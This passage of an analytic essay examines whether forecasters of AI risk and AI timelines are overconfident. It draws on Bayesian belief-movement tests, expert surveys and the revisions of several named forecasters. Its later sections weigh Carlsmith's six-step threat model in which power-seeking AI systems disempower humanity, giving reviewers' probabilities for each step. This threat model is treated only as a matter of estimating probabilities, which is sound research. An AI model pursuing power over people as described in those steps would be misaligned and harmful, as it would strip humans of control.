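Aumann's theorem applies only to people who know that they disagree, and many AI researchers may not. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they thought they differed from the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much".

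Wide disagreement about the dates doesn't show that many of the 44% who said "not much" were wrong, because some people have to be close to the middle. If "not much" means being among the 44% whose dates are nearest the median, all of them could have been right. Comparing each person's date with the median would test this. If the people who said "not much" are as far from it as everyone else, they don't know how their dates compare with other people's.

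People who wrongly believe that others agree with them could become overprecise, because their opinion seems better supported than it is. XPT participants' predictions of one another's forecasts provide some direct evidence of such mistakes. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. They apparently knew that others disagreed with them but underestimated how much.

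Participants who predicted others' forecasts well also gave lower estimates themselves. Hadshar reports that among the top fifth of predictors in each group, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. The experts' median was less than three times the superforecasters', compared with eight times in the full groups. One possible reason is that people who understand others' views give them more weight. But the top fifth included only five experts, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better.

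In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The participants treated other people's opinions as evidence, but the Forecasting Research Institute takes the finding as a sign of how much people's beliefs depend on their social and intellectual groups. If each group gives more weight to its own members, agreement within the group can make everyone more confident without adding much evidence, especially if they have all heard the same arguments.

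A simple experiment could measure how much researchers' confidence depends on false beliefs about agreement. After researchers give an estimate and say how sure they are, the organizers could show half of them the spread of their colleagues' answers, then ask everyone again. If those who wrongly thought their estimates were typical become much less sure after seeing the spread, their earlier confidence depended partly on a consensus that didn't exist.

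## Do changes of mind over time reveal too much confidence?

Eight weeks of debate barely moved the skeptics or the concerned group, but other forecasters have changed their estimates a good deal. In his April 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022, he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%. To tell whether he had been too sure of the 5%, we need to know how much a reasonable person's credence should move.

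### Changes a person can foresee

Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains that a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next change of mind. People sometimes conclude otherwise because a rational person's credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, but this only requires that possible rises and falls balance once weighted by their probabilities. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, can be 99% sure that their credence will rise. It will probably rise by one point, but it has a 1% chance of falling by 99 points.

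Some people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe should even expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows Katja Grace's example of a boat heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign after one mile. They have an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise the risk to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing one, which would lower it to zero. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should become more worried as AI advances, but only a little.

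The averaging rule also limits how likely large increases are. A credence has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. If doubling were more likely than that, the average future credence would exceed today's even if the credence fell to zero in every other case. David Thorstad, a skeptic, once put the risk at 0.00002%, so his estimate should have had at most a 0.01% chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of their credence ever falling to 99%.

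Carlsmith suspects that many people break these rules because their instincts don't respond to AI systems they can only imagine. They expect AI to get much better, but become alarmed only when they use the better systems. If they can foresee that alarm and think it will be justified, they should be more worried now. The alarm has to be justified because a person with a fear of flying can also foresee being alarmed on the plane, but that gives them no reason to think a crash is more likely.

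### Adding up the movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the averaging rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence a person saw. They square each change in the person's credence until the answer is known, then add the squares. For a rational person who starts at *p*, the total is *p*(1 − *p*) on average.

In one of their examples, someone watches two coin tosses and keeps track of the chance that both are heads.

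| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75. To see why this works in general, treat *p*(1 − *p*) as the person's uncertainty. If their credence moves from *p* to *q*, the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

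(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Since *q* equals *p* on average, the right-hand side averages zero. Each step therefore reduces uncertainty, on average, by as much as it adds movement, and no uncertainty remains at the end.

The right-hand side is positive whenever a credence moves toward 50%, so people who move too much are those whose credences tend to move back toward 50%. They may be overreacting to news or forgetting older evidence. They may also have started too close to 0% or 100%, which is overprecision. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to events that happen 20% of the time, and learns each answer all at once. Their average movement is 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 0.1825, almost four times the 0.0475 expected if 5% were accurate.

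Too little movement in a person's beliefs suggests that they are stubborn, either because they underreact to evidence or because they read it as support for what they already believe. Very stubborn people can still show too much movement if they learn the truth and have to make one huge correction.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% too much. People whose forecasts moved a lot in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half, so the excess was partly a personal habit. Careless reporting could produce the same excess, but only if a forecaster who believed the probability was 50% typically reported a number about 13 points off.

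Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone forecasting AI risk could therefore revise their estimate too much after weekly product announcements and too little after a real breakthrough.

### From 5% to 10%

For Carlsmith's 5%, the expected total movement is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A move from 5% to 10% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, about a twentieth of that total. If he had thought in 2021 that he was equally likely to move to 10% or to 0%, either move would have added 0.0025. He could then expect another 0.09 of movement at 10% and none at 0%, so the average total would still be 0.0475. A rational person can also have up to a 50% chance of doubling a credence, so his revision is not suspicious by itself.

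Carlsmith's explanation of the change is more revealing than its size. He had given a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by 2070, so his 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. He soon realized that he would be more frightened than that if he were facing such systems. He allows that new evidence may have justified some of the increase, but he mainly suggests that the first number was wrong and that it is best to say "oops". The 5% was probably too low for what he already believed, but it was hardly overprecise in the sense of being held too firmly, because he had called it "highly-unstable" when he published it.

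A single credence rarely moves enough to prove that the person holding it is irrational. If someone at 5% learns nothing until the answer arrives, the sum of their squared changes in credence has a 95% chance of being 0.0025 and a 5% chance of being 0.9025, so someone whose credence hardly moves may still be rational. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person's total has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times its expected value. For a starting credence of 5%, that threshold is 0.95, and a person who kept switching between 5% and 10% would need 380 switches to reach it.

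Repeated reversals are easier to detect by calculating how likely they are than by measuring total movement. A reader of *Predictable updating about AI risk* considered someone who goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Under Bayesian updating, each rise has at most a 2/3 chance and each fall at most a 7/8 chance, so the chance of all ten round trips is less than 0.5%. Yet their total squared movement is 0.20, only slightly above the expected 0.16, so the movement test would provide little evidence of a problem.

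Many people report that their views on AI risk swing over time. On some days Carlsmith thinks a catastrophe would be hard to avoid, and on others the argument for one seems oddly specific to him. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, an estimate given on one day is a sample from a person's opinions, and forecasters would do better to average their estimates from several days before publishing a number.

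### Thirteen years and forty-eight years

Arrival dates have no natural scale like the 0 to 1 scale for probabilities, so we can't tell whether a person's estimate moved too much without knowing how uncertain they were. Augenblick and Rabin show that the squared changes in a rational person's expected date, added up until the true date is known, equal on average the variance they stated at the start. Over a shorter period, the sum equals on average the fall in that variance.

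This rule applies to means, but surveys of AI experts usually report medians. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2100 has a median of 2030, which can only stay the same or move later. A predictable drift in a median is therefore not always a mistake.

The best-known shifts in expected dates come from ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues give combined forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task, and every occupation, better and more cheaply than humans.

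| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, but they had also been far less certain about occupations. In 2022, the dates by which they saw a 10% and a 50% chance were 31 years apart for tasks and 114 years apart for occupations. Each median moved 42% of the way toward the old 10% date.

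If the researchers' stated uncertainty followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would use 29% of the variance. That uncertainty is easily wide enough for one such shift, but not for one every year for decades. The date for tasks had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so the whole record doesn't look like overreaction.

If anything, the group's forecasts moved too little for how much more certain they became. The gap between the 10% and 50% dates for tasks shrank from 36 years in 2016 to 20 in 2023. If the forecasts are treated as bell curves, their variance fell by about 545 squared years, while the square of their movement was only 170 squared years. One person who repeatedly did this would be becoming overconfident. But the published dates cover only the earlier half of the curve, and the later half may not have narrowed in the same way.

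ESPAI also surveyed different people each time, so the table doesn't show how any individual's views changed. The 2022 survey covered two conferences and the 2023 survey covered six venues, though in 2023 researchers from the original two gave answers much like everyone else's. The 2016 date for occupations comes from only 97 responses and the 2022 date from 202, so chance may explain part of the rise and fall, but probably not the whole 48-year drop. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, a difference that large would appear in only about 1 in 200 surveys if opinion hadn't changed.

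The spread of the combined curve also includes disagreement among researchers, so a shift that is small relative to that spread could be large relative to an individual's own range. And if some researchers move their forecasts earlier while others move theirs later, the changes offset each other in the average.

Most of the shift was in the distant milestones. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the median date moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. If researchers had decided that everything would arrive about a third sooner, a task ten years away would have moved by about three years. They may have learned something that mattered only for the long run, but it is at least as likely that their long-range answers were less firm and so moved more in response to a year of excitement about ChatGPT and GPT-4.

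### The AI 2027 authors

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have left a much better record of their changes of mind. They co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI advances extremely quickly. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, some of which appear below.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
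|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's 20-year shift during 2020, from 2050 to 2030, is less certain than it looks. The 2050 date was reconstructed from a 40% chance by 2040, and the 2030 date refers to a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

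In 2021, Lifland gave a little over a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. By mid-2024, Lifland's median for AGI was 2035, which implies at least a 50% chance of arrival by 2036. If the two terms mean roughly the same thing, Lifland's credence in arrival by 2036 had grown almost fivefold. A rational person's credence should grow that much only a little more than 20% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the 2021 forecast was too confident of a late arrival.

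Some of Lifland's reasons were ordinary evidence, such as the surprising results on MATH and MMLU in 2022, but others were social. In 2021, Lifland had discounted short timelines because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. In 2024, Lifland shortened the forecast partly because of time spent around such people. Their opinions are evidence, but Lifland could have foreseen meeting them, so their influence was a poor reason to change the forecast.

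The later shift in forecasts came mostly from rebuilding the model. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April 2025 version had, mainly because it modeled progress differently. Lifland had allowed for this kind of error. In April 2025, two versions of the earlier model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, partly in case the model was flawed or missing something. By January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI had moved four years later, and two of those years came after corrections to the old model and other evidence.

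Several newspapers made the revision look bigger by comparing the authors' old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its mode is earlier than its median, so this comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the authors began writing, and Lifland says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar. But by publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

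The forecasts soon moved in the other direction. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The first reason listed is a switch to a newer version of a benchmark from METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. We would expect reversals like this from people who have not simply been slow to accept a trend. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that its uncertainty should shrink on average as evidence arrives, but could easily grow if the milestone came to seem further off. This is correct, because the rule that evidence reduces variance holds only on average.

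### The same people, nine months apart

LEAP, the panel of AI experts, asked its members twice how much impact AI might have by 2040. They assigned probabilities to levels on the Technological Richter Scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters from summer 2025 with their answers from April and May 2026. The average level each person expected stayed within one point for 74% of them, rose by more than a point for 15% and fell by more than a point for 11%.

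These points are whole levels of the scale, so the panelists were less steady than "74% within one point" suggests. In 2026, experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Combined with their average expected level of 8.06, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 levels and a variance of about 1.2. If their uncertainty was similar in 2025, the squared changes in their forecasts should add up to no more than about 1.2 by 2040.

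Because 26% of people moved by more than a level, the average squared movement over nine months was at least 0.26. If the changes followed a bell curve, it was about 0.8. The panelists therefore used between a fifth and two-thirds of their allowance of 1.2 in about 5% of the available time. Individuals' allowances may have been even smaller, since the variance of 1.2 includes disagreement among the experts.

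News may explain some of the movement, since it can arrive unevenly and this was an eventful period for AI. But people who had seen the same public news moved in opposite directions, so many of them probably worked out a new answer without remembering the old one. Random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.6 levels in each answer would produce a squared movement of 0.8. A careful forecaster would count that instability as part of their uncertainty, as they would the effect of a question's wording.

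Many of the panelists moved too much, but almost none of this shows in the group averages. The experts' mean rose by only 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, so the averages alone could make the panelists look stubborn.

### How many revisions are enough?

Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main statistical test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% contributes 0.25 on average, so the test would need 12 such questions, or about 63 that start at 5%. The questions also have to be reasonably independent.

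The movement test is better at detecting bad responses to evidence than bad starting points. In one simulation, forecasters updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 sequences of forecasts, the movement test detected the error only 6% of the time, barely more than its 5% false alarm rate. A simpler test for drift in one direction detected it 52% of the time. Researchers who want to know whether AI forecasters start out overconfident should therefore use both tests, on short-range questions that the same people answer every month until the results are known.

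## Does the evidence count more against high estimates or low ones?

People who are nearly certain of an AI catastrophe and people who almost rule one out can accuse each other of overprecision. Some of them have given very extreme numbers in public.

### Near certainty at both ends

Roman Yampolskiy, who teaches computer science at the University of Louisville, gives some of the highest estimates. In a podcast interview released on June 2, 2024, he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%, according to Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance* (2024). The host's introduction gives the figure as 99.99% "and many more nines" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Two months earlier, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* had given it as 99.999999%.

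At 99.9%, humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, and at 99.999999% it has a 1 in 100 million chance. But Yampolskiy probably doesn't mean to distinguish between them. He compares controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine, so the extra nines may just mean "impossible".

In a review of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or about 1 in 5 million. Carlsmith published the review on December 16, 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* About a tenth of the superforecasters in the XPT gave even lower probabilities, though for extinction from AI by 2100.

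The AI researcher Yann LeCun prefers to compare AI risk with other risks rather than give a number. In a debate on June 22, 2023, he argued that AI research does not pose an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). According to a viewer's summary, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, he considered the risk as small as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. TechRadar gives his estimate as below 0.01%, but scientists usually put the risk of extinction by asteroid this century below one in a million, at least a hundred times lower than that 0.01% limit. More recently, LeCun called the risk "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). That is a much weaker claim, because a nuclear holocaust is far more likely than extinction by asteroid.

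Thorstad's estimate is about 500 times closer to certainty than 0.01% or 99.99%, so people who don't expect doom can be extremely confident too. But these people were not all answering the same question. Yampolskiy was estimating the risk over a hundred years if people build superintelligence, while Thorstad's estimate covers the period to 2070 and includes the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI by then.

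### Are better forecasters more worried?

If accurate forecasters tended to give higher or lower estimates of AI risk than inaccurate ones, that would be a reason to trust one side more. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a pattern in the XPT. It scored participants on the 38 questions with known answers, divided them into four groups by accuracy, and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. It also found that the correlations between accuracy and several long-term risk estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

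The study could easily have missed a weak relationship. With 169 participants, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill. If skill explains a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15.

The questions may have been poor tests of the relevant skill. They covered bioweapons, renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and their answers were known within about three years. Someone could be good at predicting the price of hydrogen without having any useful insight into whether people can control a superhuman AI.

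The participants may also have been too similar in skill for differences to matter. The institute gave the same questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts. So even this large difference in accuracy doesn't clearly favor high or low estimates.

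More XPT questions will have answers in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on extinction. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does say so, that would be good evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, but it wouldn't show how dangerous AGI is.

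Scoring the extinction forecasts themselves would favor low estimates. If the true risk is 10%, someone who says 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting a better score than someone who says 10%, and if extinction does happen, nobody will be left to calculate the scores.

### Does underestimating AI progress discredit low estimates of risk?

The superforecasters gave low probabilities to several AI achievements that happened by 2025. This counts against their low estimates of extinction only if faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, or if the same mistake caused both sets of estimates.

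Faster progress could increase the danger by giving researchers less time to make AI safe, or reduce it if advanced AI helps them find flaws in their methods. The superforecasters seem to think it increases the danger somewhat, since their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. If their only mistake was expecting AGI too late, correcting it would bring their estimate to about 1%. The AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption, and we can't learn from benchmark scores which group is right about what happens after AGI arrives.

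The other possibility is that the superforecasters underestimated both AI progress and AI risk for the same reason. They often start from historical trends, which would make them slow to predict either a sudden jump in AI's abilities or the end of humanity. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit their overestimates of progress in climate technology.

We can estimate how much forecasters' mistakes about AI progress should change estimates of AI risk by assuming that forecasting skill carries over completely from one to the other. Suppose an observer trusted domain experts and superforecasters equally before AI won Olympiad gold. The experts had given that result a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Because the experts' probability was 3.7 times as high, the observer should now give them a weight of 79%. The weighted average of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%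 for extinction by 2100 would then rise from 1.7% to 2.4%.

Several such results would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but they all depended on better language models. Forecasting skill also probably carries over only in part, so the increase should be smaller. The superforecasters' record on AI is therefore a reason to raise the lowest estimates a little, but it gives almost no support to an estimate of 50% or 99%.

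### Many steps to disaster

People who defend low estimates point out that human extinction has never happened. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries. If the risk had been constant at more than 0.1% per century, our species would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting this long. This is good evidence that the risk from volcanoes, asteroids and other ancient dangers is small, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, because none of those centuries contained machines more capable than people.

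They also argue that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong. Carlsmith's report divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier steps have happened. The table shows the probabilities given by Thorstad, Carlsmith and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, and the product of each person's six probabilities.

| Step | Thorstad | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
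|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build powerful AI that plans and pursues goals | 75% | 65% | 77% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 0.1% | 40% | 75% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 30% | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity loses all power as a result | 0.5% | 40% | 95% |
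| This is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 5% | 44% |

Thorstad gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did that people could build such AI by 2070. Even if faster progress made him certain of it, his overall estimate would rise only from 0.000022% to 0.000029%. The argument that skeptics have underestimated AI progress therefore gives him almost no reason to change his estimate.

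His estimate is so low mainly because of two other answers. If he had given 10% both for the difficulty of making AI safe and for humanity losing all power, his result would have been 0.04%, or 2,000 times as high. His 0.1% for the difficulty of safety means he was 99.9% sure of the opposite, as confident as Yampolskiy was about extinction in the podcast interview.

Thorstad has since noted, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, that critics can question several steps: whether people will be able to build such systems by 2070, whether anyone with the means to build them will have strong incentives to do so, and what "disempowerment" means. Each doubt lowers the product, but a long list of doubts doesn't by itself justify a tiny probability. Someone who is unsure about all six steps and gives each a 50% chance gets 1.6%, far above Thorstad's answer.

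Dividing a risk into steps may also make the result too low. People can forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate each one, or they may be reluctant to give a step 99% even when that is justified. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, got 0.4% from his six answers. In a comment on the published reviews, he wrote that this surprised him because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent, and that the number of steps may have biased the result downward. Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65%, well above the 44% that his six answers imply.

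This could mean that multiplying the steps made both reviewers' estimates too low, or that their overall impressions were too high. Carlsmith favors the second explanation in some cases. In reply to a reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepted the worry about multiplying steps but argued that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

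The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter calls it a lower bound, because AI could cause a disaster without following all six steps. Carlsmith would have added only a percentage point or two for such cases, but for someone whose product is 0.00002%, other routes could easily account for almost all the risk.

### Few ways to be safe

People who defend high estimates often reverse the argument and say that survival requires many things to go right. Nate Soares, another reviewer, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that 5% is much too low, and gave an overall estimate above 77%. Lifland argued similarly in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just how it could avoid a particular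 disaster.

A risk estimate can change depending on whether the forecaster lists the steps needed for disaster or the steps needed for safety. If disaster requires six things to go wrong and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%. If safety requires six things to go right and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 98.4%. A person who knows little about any of the steps could write 50% six times in either case. Either argument therefore depends on whether its steps are necessary, and a forecaster should try both to see whether the answers agree.

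Yampolskiy makes an extreme version of the argument that safety has many requirements. He says that extremely complex software would have to work without bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake. Over a century, a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63%. But reaching 99.9% takes a constant risk of about 6.7% a year, and 0.1% a year adds up to less than 10%.

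The annual risk may not stay constant, either. People could learn to control AI better, or agree not to build the most dangerous systems. If there is a 10% chance that humanity reaches a lasting state of safety, the risk of extinction can't be higher than 90%. To defend 99.9%, Yampolskiy has to rule out almost every way humanity could reach such a state. He also says that nobody can predict what a much smarter system will do. This is a good reason to doubt that people can keep it under control, but it also makes near-certainty about the result harder to justify.

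Some defenders of high estimates argue that a low estimate is itself a strong claim. In April 2021, Rob Bensinger commented on Carlsmith's draft report that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". This objection is much stronger against an estimate of 0.00002%. But people are justifiably confident that many strange things won't happen. A reader of the reviews pointed out that anyone who considers millions of distinct possibilities must give most of them extremely low probabilities, because the total can't exceed 100%.

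A specific scenario, such as a particular company's AI killing everyone with a particular virus in 2041, deserves a tiny probability. But "AI causes human extinction" covers that scenario and countless others, so showing that each one is unlikely isn't enough to dismiss the broader claim.

A person's initial estimate affects how much evidence it would take to move them to an extreme one. The table shows how strongly the evidence would have to favor one side to move someone to Thorstad's estimate or to Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

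| Starting probability | Evidence needed to reach 0.00002% | Evidence needed to reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 million to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1% | 50,000 to 1 | 99,000 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |

Someone who starts at 50% should find Thorstad's claim much bolder than Yampolskiy's, and someone who starts at 0.1% should find the opposite. According to a comment on the Toronto debate summary, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued in the debate that people should take the risk seriously because nobody can rule it out. That is a fair objection to an estimate of zero, but it doesn't show that the risk is 10% rather than 0.1%. A low starting point is reasonable for most claims about unprecedented disasters, but either side would still find it very hard to get the evidence needed in the bottom row.

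### What happens when someone widens a range

Even if we knew that AI forecasters were generally overprecise, we wouldn't automatically know whether their estimates of catastrophe were too high or too low. Suppose disaster follows if some uncertain quantity exceeds a threshold. The quantity might be how far AI's abilities get ahead of people's ability to control it. If a forecaster's beliefs about the quantity follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the threshold is *T*, the probability of disaster is

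1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*)/*σ*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the forecaster has been overprecise and corrects for this by making the distribution 1.43 times as wide. The number is only an example, and is the factor by which the LEAP experts' ranges would have to grow to match their pooled distribution. The threshold stays where it was, but its distance from the mean in standard deviations shrinks by a factor of 1.43.

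| Position of the threshold | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations above the mean | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 24% |
| At the mean | 50% | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 84% | 76% |
| 3 standard deviations below | 99.87% | 98.2% |

Widening a distribution moves probability away from the middle in both directions, which moves every estimate of the chance of disaster toward 50% but not past it. Low estimates rise because the threshold for disaster is above the mean and more of the distribution now lies beyond it, while high estimates fall because the threshold is below the mean and more of the distribution now falls short of it.

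The lowest estimates grow by the largest factor. The 0.13% chance of disaster in the top row becomes about 13 times as large, while the 84% chance falls by only about a tenth. But this doesn't mean overprecision is a special problem for optimists, because the chance of survival in the bottom row also grows from 0.13% to 1.8%.

If the XPT medians for extinction by 2100 came from distributions like these, the same correction would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 3.1% and the AI experts' from 3% to 9.4%. Both groups would have been too confident of survival. The gap between their estimates would grow in percentage points, although the ratio would shrink from about eight to about three.

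Correcting a bias toward underestimation raises both low and high estimates. If the forecaster should raise the mean by one of the original standard deviations, the 0.13% estimate becomes 2.3% and the 84% estimate becomes 97.7%. Widening the distribution also raises the low estimate, but it lowers the high one. If faster AI progress brings greater danger, the superforecasters' mistakes about AI are a reason to raise the mean, and people with low estimates have more to correct than people with high ones.

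These calculations may not apply to any real person's estimate, because a person can state a probability without having a distribution behind it. Thorstad multiplied six answers together, and Yampolskiy argued that control is impossible. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives a 10% to 20% chance, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. None of them has given a mean, a standard deviation or a threshold, so the factor of 1.43 can't be applied to their estimates.

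Someone whose estimate rests on an argument can allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. If Thorstad thought his argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the risk would be 5% in that case, his overall estimate would be about 0.05%, more than 2,000 times his published figure. With the same allowance, even Yampolskiy's most extreme estimate would fall to about 99%, leaving humanity a nearly 1 in 100 chance of survival.

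Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and gives their own argument a 1% chance of being wrong will hardly change their estimate. It will end up between 4.95%, if they would otherwise think catastrophe impossible, and 5.95%, if they would otherwise think it certain. A larger allowance for error would move the estimate further, but it could move up or down, so evidence that people are generally overprecise doesn't show whether 5% is too high or too low.
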